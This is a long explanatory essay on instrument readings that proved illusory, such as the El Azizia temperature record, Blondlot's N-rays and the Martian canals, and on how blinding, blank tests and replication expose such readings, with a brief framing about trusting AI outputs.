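# Instrument readings that were trusted and proved illusory, and what they suggest about trusting AI outputs

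## What makes an instrument reading trustworthy, and how can it be illusory?

Scientists learn about most of the world through instruments, which sometimes give readings of things that do not exist. Trained people have reported such readings in good faith, and other specialists have believed them. Physicists described N-rays, a supposed new radiation; astronomers mapped canals on Mars; chemists studied polywater, a supposed new form of water. Historians and philosophers of science use these episodes to study how people tell a real effect from one produced by the apparatus or the observer. People who rely on artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem, since an AI system's output often fits what they expected and comes from a process they have not inspected.

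### Readings, targets and artefacts

When a nurse puts a thermometer under a patient's tongue and the mercury stops at 39°C, the target is the patient's body temperature and the reading is the number beside the top of the mercury. A reading is what an observer or device reports about the target before anyone interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* likewise separates an instrument's "indications" from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object itself and usually include an estimate of uncertainty, such as a mass of 20 grams, give or take one. Getting from an indication to an outcome takes assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration, and different assumptions can lead to different outcomes from the same indication. For example, anyone who measures length with a metal rod on a hot day has to allow for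 the rod's expansion.

An artefact is a reading produced by the instrument, the sample preparation or the observer rather than by the thing it is supposed to measure. If a patient has just drunk hot tea, the thermometer may read 39°C, but that reading is not evidence of fever. Researchers use the word constantly but long had no agreed definition of it. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes how a laboratory struggled for months to persuade reviewers that its main finding was not an artefact. This struck the scholar Dan-Cohen, who looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science and found none.

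Thermometers have also produced illusory readings. On 13 September 1922, an observer at an Italian fort in El Azizia, Libya, recorded an air temperature of 58°C, and for 90 years reference works listed it as the highest ever measured on Earth. In *World Heat Record Overturned*, Burt (2012) describes how he and others reopened the case. The fort had apparently used an old type of thermometer in which a small slide marks the day's maximum. The observer should read the bottom of the slide. The slide spanned seven degrees of the scale, so reading the top would give a maximum seven degrees too high.

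### Two theories behind one number

A theory of the instrument explains how the target is supposed to produce the reading. In the nurse's thermometer, roughly, heat passes from the mouth to the bulb until the two are equally warm, the mercury expands evenly as it warms, and the column climbs a tube of constant width. A theory of the target describes the thing being measured, which makes some readings expected and others surprising. We know from medicine that infection raises body temperature by a few degrees, so a reading of 39°C is unremarkable in a patient with influenza and 50°C is absurd.

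Users depend on the theory behind their instrument, though few could state it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), a thermometer reading loses its value as evidence if that kind of thermometer, used in that way, does not follow a patient's temperature, whether or not the user has ever thought about the matter.

A reading can mislead when it fits the theory of the thing being measured and nobody has checked the theory of how the instrument works. A nurse would replace a thermometer that read 50°C but not one that read 39°C in a flushed patient, even though hot tea could have produced that reading as easily as a fever. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped checking for the same reason. They measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, and obtained 1, the value their model of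 orbiting electrons predicted. They then stopped looking for systematic errors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). The ratio was important enough that others measured it many times, and the value they settled on disagreed with the prediction.

The two theories sometimes overlap. A person who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated has already assumed the answer for mercury. Calibrating the thermometer against one that works on another principle, such as the pressure of a gas at constant volume, avoids this problem. The early makers of thermometers could not do this, because they had no trusted thermometer to calibrate against. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book, gives figures for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at the freezing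 point and 100 at the boiling point, but when the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one 5. When the mercury one reads 50, the others read 44 and 26. To learn which liquid expands evenly, one seems to need a true temperature scale, which itself seems to require the right liquid. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Henri Victor Regnault, a leading French experimentalist of the nineteenth century, got out of this circle without finding an unquestionable starting point. He asked only whether thermometers of a single type agreed with one another, and gave up on types that failed.

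### Understanding, intervening and replicating

There are three broad ways to check a reading. One is to understand how the instrument works, which means having a tested theory of the instrument, including how it can fail. An observer who knew what the slide was for would have read the correct end of it. But understanding protects only against the faults that someone has thought of.

Intervention means changing something to see whether the reading changes as it should. If the nurse moves the thermometer from the patient's mouth to a glass of iced water, the column should fall. Two kinds of intervention matter especially for illusory readings. In a blank test, the experimenter removes the supposed cause and checks that the reading disappears. A thermometer that has been shaken down and left in a cool room should not read 39. In a known-answer test, the tester gives the observer or the instrument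 a target whose true state the tester already knows, such as melting ice. Passing such a test is evidence only about conditions like the test's. The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all pass at 0 and at 100, but between those points they differ by more than 20 degrees.

People are part of many instruments, and a person who knows that the cause is absent may stop seeing the effect for that reason alone. Blinding guards against this by keeping the observer from knowing which condition the tester has set up. James Chadwick combined blinding with a blank test in the 1920s, when two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements, including silicon, give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers in both laboratories watched a screen for the faint flashes such particles make. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon, but Ernest Rutherford's did not.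 Chadwick, who worked with Rutherford, visited Pettersson's laboratory and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between normal running and an arrangement in which no particle could reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions. This showed that their counts could not be evidence either way about silicon, though it did not settle whether silicon gives off particles. Chadwick could show this without a theory of the nucleus or an explanation of why the assistants saw the flashes.

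Independent replication means that other people repeat a measurement without sharing the original's likely sources of error. Avoiding the same sources of error matters more than having someone else take the reading. If a second nurse takes the patient's temperature with the same thermometer, or with another from the same badly marked batch, the agreement is weak evidence that the reading is correct. Shared error occurs when one fault makes several apparently separate readings wrong in the same way. Regnault's test could miss it, since thermometers of one type can agree perfectly and all be wrong. The other weather stations in north-western Libya in 1922 were a better check on El Azizia, because a misreading at the fort could not have affected them.

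### Hacking's case for intervention and Franklin's strategies

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people come to trust an instrument more by doing things with it than by knowing its theory. His slogan was "Don't just peer: interfere." A biologist pushes a fine glass needle into a cell under the microscope, turns a screw, and watches fluid ooze from the tip; after that it is hard to doubt that the cell is there as imaged. Hacking held that theory is necessary for making a microscope but not for using one. People rightly believed much of what they saw before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how a microscope forms its image, and they went on believing it when his explanation overturned the old one. Hacking also argued from coincidence. Electron microscopes showed small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets,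 and his mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove them artefacts. Skaer fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so that he could find the same spots under a fluorescence microscope and compare the images. The dots lay in the same places. The two processes have almost no physics in common, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. The grid's structure was also known, because its makers draw it large in ink and shrink it photographically. Hacking thought such agreement an excellent reason for belief, though not a conclusive one.

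Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of experiment, accepted all this and asked what to do when only one type of instrument exists, or when nobody can intervene, as with a radio telescope pointed at a distant galaxy. He listed seven further strategies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Experimenters can check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena, as when a new spectrometer shows the familiar lines of hydrogen. They can look for artefacts that ought to be present, such as the spectrum of the oil used to suspend a sample. They can eliminate the plausible sources of error. They can argue from the pattern in the results. A bad telescope might have shown Galileo stray spots of light near Jupiter, but probably not spots that eclipse one another's light and obey Kepler's law of orbits. They can point to a well-supported theory of the phenomenon, as physicists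 did when two experiments put the mass of the W particle at about 81 and 80 units against a prediction of 82. They can use an apparatus that rests on well-supported theory. And they can use statistics, with a threshold that allows for the number of places searched. Particle physicists in the 1960s raised theirs from three standard deviations to four after someone pointed out how many graphs they plotted each year.

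Franklin did not present the list as a set of rules, and he said that no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result. The conclusion in one of his own examples proved wrong. Scientists argued that electric discharges detected at Saturn came from the planet's rings, because they had ruled out faulty telemetry, dust and lightning, and both Voyager spacecraft had recorded the discharges. Later observations traced them to lightning storms in Saturn's atmosphere, so the signals were real but the scientists had ruled out the true cause. Support from a theory of the target also needs care, since it strengthened the case for the W particle but misled Einstein and de Haas. The difference was that the W experimenters also had other grounds for their claim.

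The sociologist Harry Collins raised a deeper objection, which he called the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives correct results, so there seems to be no independent way to settle a dispute about a new phenomenon. Collins argued that scientists settle it by negotiation, shaped partly by their careers and interests. His main example was Joseph Weber, who reported gravitational waves that six other experiments failed to find. Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons for their verdict. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them, but neither he nor they could detect such pulses with his method of analysis. Weber suggested that real waves gave longer pulses, which his method would catch better. The critics searched their data for long pulses, and also analyzed it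 with his method, but still found nothing. Collins has a point that testing with artificial pulses relies on their resembling real ones, and nobody then had a real one for comparison. Still, the failure of Weber's method to detect the test pulses left little reason to trust his reported waves.

### Three meanings of "exposed"

Histories of illusory readings tend to combine three events when they say that somebody exposed the error. These are the first strong evidence that the reading was wrong, the explanation of how the artefact arose, and the end of belief among specialists. They often have different dates and are the work of different people.

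Climate Central (2012) recounts that the El Azizia reading was controversial from its first publication, because the Mediterranean is close enough to moderate the heat there and nearby stations had been far cooler that day. Still, the official who had verified the reading in 1922 later defended it, more or less, in two studies, and Burt accepted it with some suspicion until 2010, when a Polish weather researcher's chart of the station's September temperatures alarmed him.

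Early in 2011 Khalid El Fadli, who directed the climate department of Libya's weather service, found the original log sheet. The handwriting changes on 11 September 1922, two days before the record, and the new observer entered the maximum temperatures in the column for the minimum. From that date the station's maxima averaged 7°C above those of four other stations in the region, a difference equal to the length of the thermometer's slide. That the observer misread the thermometer remains a reconstruction, since nobody can check directly how the readings were taken. ASU News' *World's hottest temperature cools a bit* reports that the investigating committee, appointed by the World Meteorological Organization, called it the most compelling scenario. Pelino, Bessemoulin and colleagues (2013), the committee's paper, lists the observer's probable inexperience as one of five major concerns. The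 committee voted unanimously in January 2012 to reject the record.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, disagreement with numerous other results can be enough to discount an experiment even when nobody has located its fault. A reading can also remain accepted after researchers have proposed an explanation for its error. The temperature record that replaced El Azizia's may be an example. It is a reading of 134°F (56.7°C) from Death Valley, California, on 10 July 1913. *Death Valley Illusion* (Spencer, Christy and Reid, 2026) compared the station with others at higher elevations over 102 years of Julys and concluded that the reading was about 14°F too high. According to Axios' *Huntsville researchers challenge hottest temperature record* (2025), the researchers believe that the observer replaced the proper measurements with hotter ones from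 the veranda of the ranch house. When Axios reported this in November 2025, the official record still stood, and the decision lay with another committee of the World Meteorological Organization.

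## How were N-rays seen, and what showed that they were not there?

René Blondlot, professor of physics at Nancy in eastern France, announced a new kind of radiation in March 1903 and soon named it N-rays, after the city. Over the next three years, he and about a hundred others reported that the rays passed through wood and metal, bent in prisms, and came from lamps, steel and the human body. The rays did not exist. Blondlot was a respected physicist who had measured the speed of radio waves and of electrical signals in wires, and the Academy of Sciences in Paris had twice given him a prize. In *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot*, the historian Martins examined Blondlot's papers and found no obvious error of method.

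### A spark for a detector

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, but in 1903 physicists still did not know what they were. Many suspected that they were waves like light, only much shorter. One way to test this was to look for polarisation. Light waves vibrate across their direction of travel, and in a polarised beam they all vibrate along one line. Blondlot looked for polarisation with a tiny electric spark between two metal points. X-rays strengthen such a spark, and he had used this effect the year before to measure their speed. If the rays from his tube were polarised, the spark should brighten when the points lay in one direction but not when he turned them 90 degrees. On 2 February 1903 he reported that the spark behaved this way.

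He then put quartz and similar substances in the beam and found that they rotated its polarisation, as they do with light. This puzzled him because substances that rotate polarised light also refract it, and Röntgen and others had tried and failed to refract X-rays. So Blondlot narrowed the beam with two slits in sheets of lead, placed the spark to one side where a straight beam would miss it, and set a quartz prism in the path. The spark brightened, but not when he reversed the prism or replaced it with a flat plate of quartz. He concluded that he had been studying a new radiation from the tube, not X-rays.

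Blondlot's reasoning holds if the brightness of the spark measured some kind of radiation. When the readings conflicted with what physicists knew about X-rays, he could have doubted his detector, but he supposed instead that it was detecting a different kind of radiation. This was not reckless in 1903. Physicists had recently discovered radio waves (1888), X-rays (1895) and radioactivity (1896), and no theory ruled out N-rays, though none predicted them. MIT Libraries' *Year 44* (2011) adds that there was glory in finding new rays, since Röntgen had just won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

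### Judging a faint light

Blondlot's spark burned whether or not the rays were present, so the reading was a person's judgement that it had become brighter. Martins points out in Blondlot's defence that Röntgen, too, did his first work without measuring intensity. But Röntgen's screen was dark without the rays and glowed with them, which is much easier to judge than a small change in an existing light.

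By May 1903 Blondlot had concluded that an ordinary gas lamp with a glowing mantle gave off the rays. He enclosed it in an iron cylinder with a thin aluminium window, so that no visible light escaped. As well as the spark, he used as detectors a small blue gas flame, which he saw grow whiter in the rays, and calcium sulphide, which glows for a while after exposure to sunlight and which he saw grow brighter. For the spark and the flame he recommended looking through ground glass, which spread the light into a soft patch. He reported that lead or a single wet cigarette paper stopped the rays, while aluminium, dry wood and salt water let them through.

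His measurements agreed well with one another. Two quartz lenses of very different focal length gave refractive indices of 2.93 and 2.94. In January 1904 he used an aluminium prism to split the rays into eight beams. Three diffraction gratings gave wavelengths of 0.0081, 0.0080 and 0.0084 micrometres for one of these beams. John Burke, a physicist at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, had tried and failed to see N-rays, yet he thought that a man who had measured their wavelength had probably observed something objective. But all these measurements depended on someone judging, in the dark, where a faint glow was brightest, so they could all share the same error.

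In July 1903 Blondlot focused the rays on a detector that did not depend on that judgement, a thermopile, which turns heat into an electric current. It responded to a candle 12 metres away but not to N-rays. Heinrich Rubens, an expert on infrared radiation in Berlin, told him that an even more sensitive instrument had not responded either. Blondlot concluded that N-rays were not a form of heat radiation.

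Otto Lummer, another Berlin physicist, offered an explanation in December 1903 that needed no rays. The centre of the retina consists mostly of cones, which work poorly in dim light, and the area around it is rich in rods, which work well. When an eye used to the dark shifts slightly, the image of a faint object can move onto the rods, and the object seems to brighten although its light has not changed. Blondlot's own advice made this more likely. In 1904 he instructed observers never to stare at the source but to "see this source without looking at it", as Bloch quotes him in *René Blondlot et les rayons N*. Warmth was another cause of error, because it makes phosphorescent screens brighten. In January 1904 S. G. Brown reported from England that body heat alone had made his screen glow more strongly near him.

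### The photographs

Photographs seemed to answer the charge that N-rays existed only in the observer's perception. The rays did not affect a photographic plate, but Blondlot could photograph the spark with and without them, and he published the results in February 1904. The spark sat in a cardboard box open at the bottom, above a plate twice the length of the box. The plate lay in a sliding holder that also carried a shield of lead and wet paper. In one position, the shield stopped the rays from reaching the spark, and the spark's light fell on one half of the plate. In the other, the rays reached the spark, and its light fell on the other half. To even out changes in the spark, Blondlot exposed the halves alternately, five seconds at a time, until each had had ten turns. In 39 of his 40 trials, the half exposed under N-rays showed the stronger image.

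The person moving the holder worked by hand in the dark, counting the beats of a metronome, and knew which half ought to come out stronger. If he lingered a quarter of a second on that half at each turn, it would get 2.5 seconds more than the other half's 50, or 5 per cent more. The spark itself varied by more than 5 per cent, but its variations would favour each half about equally often, whereas the lingering would always favour the same one. It is less clear whether such a small excess could produce the images. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had visited Nancy and seen no effect himself, found the photographs conclusive because he thought the differences were too clear for such errors to have caused them.

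### How large the literature grew

The *Comptes rendus*, the weekly journal of the Academy of Sciences, is usually said to have published 4 papers on N-rays in the first half of 1903 and 54 in the first half of 1904. Martins found 53 in its index for the later period, compared with 5 on radioactivity. Augustin Charpentier, professor of medical physics at Nancy, wrote the most, with 13, while Blondlot wrote 7. Charpentier reported that muscles and nerves gave off N-rays and that he could trace the outline of a living person's heart with a phosphorescent detector. Jean Becquerel, the 25-year-old son of the discoverer of radioactivity, reported that chloroform could suppress the rays from sand and metals as it did those from animals.

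Counts of the papers on N-rays differ widely. The French psychologist Henri Piéron wrote a history of the affair in 1907, and The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) cites 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. George Stradling surveyed the literature the same year, and his monthly figures, which Martins reproduces, add up to 171 papers, 122 in favour of the rays and 49 against. Small differences in what each man called an original paper could explain the gap between these two counts. Bloch gives a figure that many retellings repeat, nearly 300 articles in three years. That is too high for original research, but the extra hundred or more may be summaries, translations and popular pieces.

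### Failures to repeat, and the insensitive eye

As early as September 1903, at a meeting in Berlin, Walter Kaufmann of Bonn, Paul Drude of Giessen, a physicist named Donath and Rubens all said that they had tried Blondlot's experiments and seen nothing. Rubens had spent a long time on them and had written to Blondlot, who sent him details of his arrangement. Later accounts say that Lord Kelvin and William Crookes also failed. Some researchers outside France reported success, including F. E. Hackett in Ireland, but most of the successful reports came from France.

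Blondlot's explanation, in November 1903, was that people differ greatly in their ability to perceive small changes in a weak light. Some saw the effect of N-rays at once, while others could barely distinguish it and needed practice. This is true of faint lights in general, but it allowed every sighting to count as confirmation and every failure to be blamed on insensitive or untrained eyes. Burke commented that Blondlot must have found a radiation to which some men are blind and others are not. The defence later took a national form, which The Spectator reported with some amusement. It held that only the Latin races could see the rays, because fog had dulled British senses and beer had dulled German ones.

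The American physicists Ramsey and Haseman showed how easily an honest search for N-rays could seem to succeed. In *An Investigation of N-Rays*, they describe working for some months in Indiana with a gas lamp in an iron pipe. They soon stopped judging by eye, because the faint spot of light they were watching seemed to brighten and move in circles on its own, and turned to photography. Some plates showed a slight difference between the shielded and unshielded halves of their phosphorescent screen. The difference remained when they hung a sheet of lead to block any rays, so they attributed it to heat or to unevenness in the screen's initial glow.

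They briefly thought they had succeeded with the spark. It dimmed whenever they swung a lead screen into the path of the rays and recovered when they swung it out, just as Blondlot had described. Then they changed the apparatus a little and the effect reversed. The weight of the moving screen was tilting the table very slightly, which disturbed the vibrating contact in the coil that powered the spark. All their final results were negative, but they still could not believe that men of Blondlot's reputation would rush to publish without being certain.

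Enrico Salvioni, professor of physics at Messina, went further. He began as a believer and spent months looking for the rays before he thought he could see a faint luminous grid brighten at certain distances from a quartz lens. As he moved the grid in finer steps, he found more bright positions, until there were 50 or 60 within less than 20 centimetres. In July 1904 he published a second paper with a blank test. The bright positions still appeared when he switched off or took away the lamp, removed the lens, or put lead in the way. They became less distinct when he took more care to guard against suggestion. Two months before the most famous visit to Nancy, Salvioni had shown that a sincere observer could get the readings without the rays, though he did not declare that N-rays were unreal.

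### Robert Wood's three hours in Nancy

Robert Wood, an American specialist in optics, attended a scientific congress in Cambridge in the late summer of 1904. Rubens urged him to go to Nancy, where he spent three hours or more in the laboratory. Wood described the visit in *The n-Rays* (1904), a letter published in *Nature* on 29 September, without naming Blondlot or the city.

Wood's hosts began with the spark. An aluminium lens was supposed to concentrate the rays on it, and a hand placed in their path was supposed to dim it. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the beam. They never gave a correct answer. While he held his hand still in the beam, they reported the screen as bright and dark by turns, and when he moved it, their reports had no relation to the movements. This blinded,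 known-answer test did not depend on Wood's eyesight, because men who could see the rays should have known when he was blocking them. It therefore answered the defence about insensitive eyes that had protected N-rays for a year.

They also showed him the photographs and exposed a plate while he watched. He estimated that the spark's brightness fluctuated by 25 per cent, which he thought enough to rule out accurate work. He pointed out that someone who knew the arrangement was shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. He also doubted that a plate could clearly record a change that the average eye could not detect.

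Next, the rays were supposed to pass through a vertical slit about 3 mm wide in wet cardboard and then through an aluminium prism that would spread them into a spectrum. A fine screw slowly moved a line of phosphorescent paint, about half a millimetre wide, across the spectrum. The experimenters said that moving the line less than 0.1 mm was enough to change its brightness.

Elementary optics already gave a reason to doubt this. A slit 3 mm wide lets through a band of rays about 3 mm wide. A prism can shift bands of different wavelengths sideways by different amounts, but without a lens to focus them, each stays roughly as wide as before. Two such bands shifted 0.1 mm relative to each other still overlap over about 97 per cent of their width, so they cannot form separate bright and dark places 0.1 mm apart. The painted line was also five times too wide to resolve such detail. When Wood objected,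 his hosts replied that this was one of the inexplicable and astounding properties of the rays.

A physicist in Canada, C. Schenck, applied the same kind of reasoning to Blondlot's published figures. The slit was 5 mm wide and stood 14 cm from the lamp, so the beam spread over about 2 degrees, which is more than the 1.5 degrees between two of the beams Blondlot claimed to have separated. Schenck allowed that a focusing lens might have made the measurement possible, but Blondlot had described none, and in the experiment that Wood saw the lens had been taken away. Martins, who defends Blondlot on many points, calls this analysis devastating and notes that Blondlot never answered it.

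Wood removed the prism in the dark and found that this "did not seem to interfere in any way" with where the experimenters located the bright and dark places. Without a prism there was nothing to bend the rays, so the spectrum should have vanished. He also asked Blondlot and his assistant to tell from the painted line whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the right or to the left. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence on its own. It counts for more because the same men claimed to locate the rays to a fraction of a millimetre.

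The last demonstrations used a large steel file, a supposed source of N-rays, which should have made spots of luminous paint look sharper when it came near them. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm towards and away from the screen, and his colleague reported the usual changes. The same man said that he could read a clock in the dim room only when he held the file near his eyes. Wood then held it for him and secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, but the clock remained just as visible. Wood wrote that he left "with a distinct feeling of depression" and almost certain that the changes in brightness were imaginary.

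### Two blind tests that did not take place

Wood ended by proposing an experiment for the photographs, the one part of the evidence he had not tested. He suggested making two identical-looking screens of thin aluminium, each with paper inside and sealed with wax. One would hold wet paper, which should stop N-rays, and the other dry paper, which should let them through. One person would choose the screen for each exposure and keep a record, sometimes using the same screen several times in a row. Another would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place. Wood thought a dozen or more photographs would be enough, and that the work would take a day. If N-rays had no effect, the chance of matching all twelve plates to the record would be one in 4,096.

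The other proposal came from the *Revue scientifique*, a popular French science magazine where Piéron was an editor. He was 23, and he had tried and failed to reproduce the main experiments. In October 1904 the magazine printed Wood's letter in French, and in the following weeks it published the opinions of dozens of scientists. Some who had done no experiments of their own said they believed in the rays because they trusted Blondlot. The magazine also proposed a simple trial. Somebody would take a set of identical boxes and seal lead in some and tempered steel, which was supposed to emit N-rays, in the others. Blondlot or his assistants would then say which boxes held the steel.

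According to The Spectator, Blondlot refused the test because the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial", and left everyone to form their own opinion. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to a British journal in March 1904 that, out of a great many people, he had met only three or four who could not see the effects. If almost anyone could see them, they should have been strong enough to test with a box. The effects may really have been delicate, but then the precise measurements of wavelength needed another explanation.

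### How much of the legend is true

The usual story gives Wood all the credit and centers on his removal of the prism, which takes up only half a sentence in his letter, with the hedge "did not seem to". In Bloch's version, Wood slipped the prism into his pocket under cover of darkness. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* presents the removal as a trick, after which Wood asked Blondlot to repeat the observation and Blondlot insisted that he saw the same pattern. Hines, introducing a reprint of the letter in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, dates the visit to 1903 and adds that *Nature* sent Wood. The letter does not mention a pocket, a request to repeat the measurement or anything Blondlot said about the pattern.

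In his 1993 article *The Theatre of the Blind*, the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore objected to this story. He argued, roughly, that people who condemn Blondlot for uncontrolled observations in the dark accept the prism episode on the word of one sceptical visitor, Wood, who was also working in the dark. Martins raises the same suspicion, that Wood, who admitted he arrived in doubt, could have exaggerated, left out experiments that worked, or even made things up.

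Judging by the letter, the objection damages the legend more than it damages Wood's case. Nobody else recorded the trials, and Wood did not say how many times he used his hand or swapped the file, but his case never rested on the prism alone. The letter describes several kinds of test, all with the same outcome, and Salvioni had already got his readings with the source switched off. Schenck's calculation used Blondlot's own numbers, so it did not depend on Wood's honesty.

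Martins's claim that the decline began before Wood's letter is better supported. In Stradling's figures, papers in favour of N-rays fell from 17 in June 1904 to 10 in July and to 1 each in August and September, and Wood's letter appeared only at the end of September. Summer holidays usually cut the output of the *Comptes rendus* by about 40 per cent, which is too little to account for the drop. Martins attributes it to several developments around June: the increasingly incredible claims of Charpentier and Becquerel, new studies of how the eye misjudges faint light, Salvioni's papers, and Piéron's campaign in the *Revue scientifique*. Wood's letter then made it much harder for the subject to recover, but it did not cause the collapse. Lummer had published his explanation of the error before most of the papers in favour of the rays appeared.

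Historians also differ on why so many people believed. Mary Jo Nye, who wrote the standard history of the affair in 1980, stressed French national pride, Nancy's rivalry with Paris, ambition, and recent discoveries that had left scientists open to further surprises. Irving Klotz, whose conclusion Bloch endorses, described a collective self-deception with Blondlot as its first victim. Martins replies to Nye that most of the pressures she lists also acted on Pierre and Marie Curie, whose work on radioactivity was sound. Those pressures may explain why people wanted N-rays to be real, but not what was wrong with the experiments. The experiments were not blinded, which would have been a fault in any country.

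Martins's best evidence that the N-ray controversy was not neatly resolved comes from Blondlot's photographic experiments. In November 1904 Blondlot attached a rotating drum that recorded every movement of the photographic plate. The total exposures of the plate's two halves never differed by more than half a second in 50 seconds. He then deliberately gave about a second more to the half without N-rays, and in all 12 trials the half supposedly exposed to N-rays still came out stronger. In 1905 he reported 35 more trials, all in the same direction. Martins concludes that only fraud could explain such results, but he thinks it very unlikely that Blondlot's assistant, whom some historians have suspected, committed it.

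Honest error is still possible, however. The drum dealt with timing, but the operators still knew which half should be stronger, and Blondlot had called adjusting the spark the most delicate part of the experiment. The tilting table in Indiana shows that moving a screen can unintentionally alter a spark. Blondlot guarded against some faults of this sort, for example by comparing paper soaked in pure water with paper soaked in salt water, so the exact cause is still unknown. Burke in Cambridge, and Lummer and Rubens in Germany, had tried the earlier version of the experiment and got equal images. Martins replies that none of the attempts to repeat the experiment used sparks as faint as Blondlot's. A test with Wood's sealed screens could have settled the matter.

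In January 1906 Éleuthère Mascart, a leading French authority on optics, reported a last trial with the prism. He, Blondlot and two others had each moved a phosphorescent line and noted where it brightened, and they found nearly the same places. But the bright places were only about 5 or 6 mm apart, and the observers' positions for the same one differed by as much as 2.4 mm, so the agreement was looser than it first appears. One critic suggested that the observers had unconsciously memorised the positions, which Martins thinks is implausible. Martins mentions no run in which somebody secretly took the prism away. The report convinced only those who already believed in N-rays. Blondlot retired early, continued his research on N-rays for years, and deposited several sealed papers with the Academy.

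## Why did skilled astronomers see canals on Mars?

Most physicists gave up N-rays within about three years, but astronomers argued over the canals of Mars for almost ninety. Robert Wood could test N-rays by going to Nancy and putting his hand in the beam. Nobody could interfere with Mars, so skeptics tested the observers by giving them something else to look at.

### From channels to irrigation

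In 1877 Mars came unusually close to Earth, and Giovanni Schiaparelli, director of the Brera Observatory in Milan, drew a network of fine dark lines on it. He called them *canali*, which means channels, but the popular English translation was "canals". According to *Maunder on Mars* (RH, 2009), Schiaparelli was new to observing the planet. Nathaniel Green, an English artist who had watched it for years with a powerful telescope, made a very different map that year. According to a contemporary reviewer in the Edinburgh Review, only Schiaparelli saw the lines for some time, and then other observers gradually confirmed them.

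Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian, founded an observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona, in 1894 to study Mars. Sheehan recounts in *The Planet Mars* that on 22 May Lowell told a Boston audience that the canal network was probably the work of intelligent beings. He first looked at Mars from Flagstaff nine days later. On 19 June he noted, "With the best will in the world I can certainly see no canals." When he returned to the telescope in August, he drew many. He watched the south polar cap melt and the canals darken one after another, starting in the south, some weeks after the meltwater should have reached them. He thought plants would need about that long to sprout, and concluded that the inhabitants of a drying planet had built the canals to irrigate oases where the lines met.

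Some skilled observers never saw the lines. Edward Emerson Barnard, perhaps the most respected observer of the time, drew Mars through the 36-inch telescope at Lick Observatory in 1894, and McCabe notes that Barnard never saw the canals. Two of Lowell's loyal assistants, Vesto Slipher and Carl Lampland, drew only a few diffuse bands and streaks.

### What the telescopes could show

Light spreads a little when it passes through a round lens, so the image of a point is a small blurred disc. Two points merge if the angle between them is less than about 1.22λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the diameter of the lens. This is the diffraction limit, and better glass cannot improve on it. For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, the 24-inch (0.61 m) telescope that Lowell installed in 1896 has a limit of 0.23 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

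At its closest, Mars is about 24 arcseconds wide in the sky. The planet is about 6,780 km across, so one arcsecond covers about 280 km of it. Lowell's telescope could separate details about 64 km apart at best. The 33-inch (0.83 m) telescope at Meudon, near Paris, has a limit of 0.17 arcseconds, or about 47 km.

The air usually blurred Mars more than diffraction did. Moving pockets of warmer and cooler air bend the light, and on an ordinary night they blur a star to about one arcsecond. Only about 24 patches of that size fit across Mars. Sometimes the air steadies for a fraction of a second, so observers waited for those moments and drew what they remembered. Lowell also covered the outer part of his 24-inch lens. *Treading Carefully* (Sheehan, 2019) reports that he often used only 12 to 16 inches of it for Mars. This can make an image look steadier and reduce false colour, but at 12 inches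 the diffraction limit doubles to 0.45 arcseconds, or about 128 km on Mars.

A dark line much narrower than these limits can still be visible, because it removes a little light from a strip of the image. But it looks like a faint streak as wide as the blur, and the observer cannot tell whether the line is continuous. Even in perfect air, a row of dark spots 50 km apart would merge into a streak in the 24-inch telescope and barely begin to separate in the 33-inch.

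Astronomers understood diffraction in the telescope well, as George Airy had worked out the diffraction image of a star in 1835. They knew much less about the last part of the instrument, the eye. At a magnification of 320, which one observer used at Meudon, Mars looks about 2 degrees wide, four times the width of the full Moon. The finest details the telescope can resolve then appear about 53 arcseconds apart, slightly closer than the 60 arcseconds or so that a person with normal sight can separate. The evidence for canals therefore came from the limit of vision, and astronomers had hardly tested what careful observers report seeing there.

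### The schoolboys of Greenwich

E. Walter Maunder, who ran the photographic and spectroscopic department at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, suggested in 1894 that the canals were details too small to see separately, which the eye merged into lines. Green thought they were the edges of regions that differed slightly in shade. A third suggestion, based on experiments by B. W. Lane in 1902, was that the outlines of the planet's dark areas were enough to make people see lines between them.

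Evans and Maunder (1903), in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars*, tested these ideas in 13 experiments. Their observers were pupils at the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, mostly aged 12 to 14, who did not know what Mars looked like through a telescope or that people disagreed about it. About twenty boys at a time usually sat 17 to 38 feet from a drawing of Mars that was 3 to 6 inches wide. Each boy got a sheet of paper with a circle on it and instructions to draw everything he could see and be sure of. Nobody mentioned lines or dots, and supervisors made sure the boys did not copy one another.

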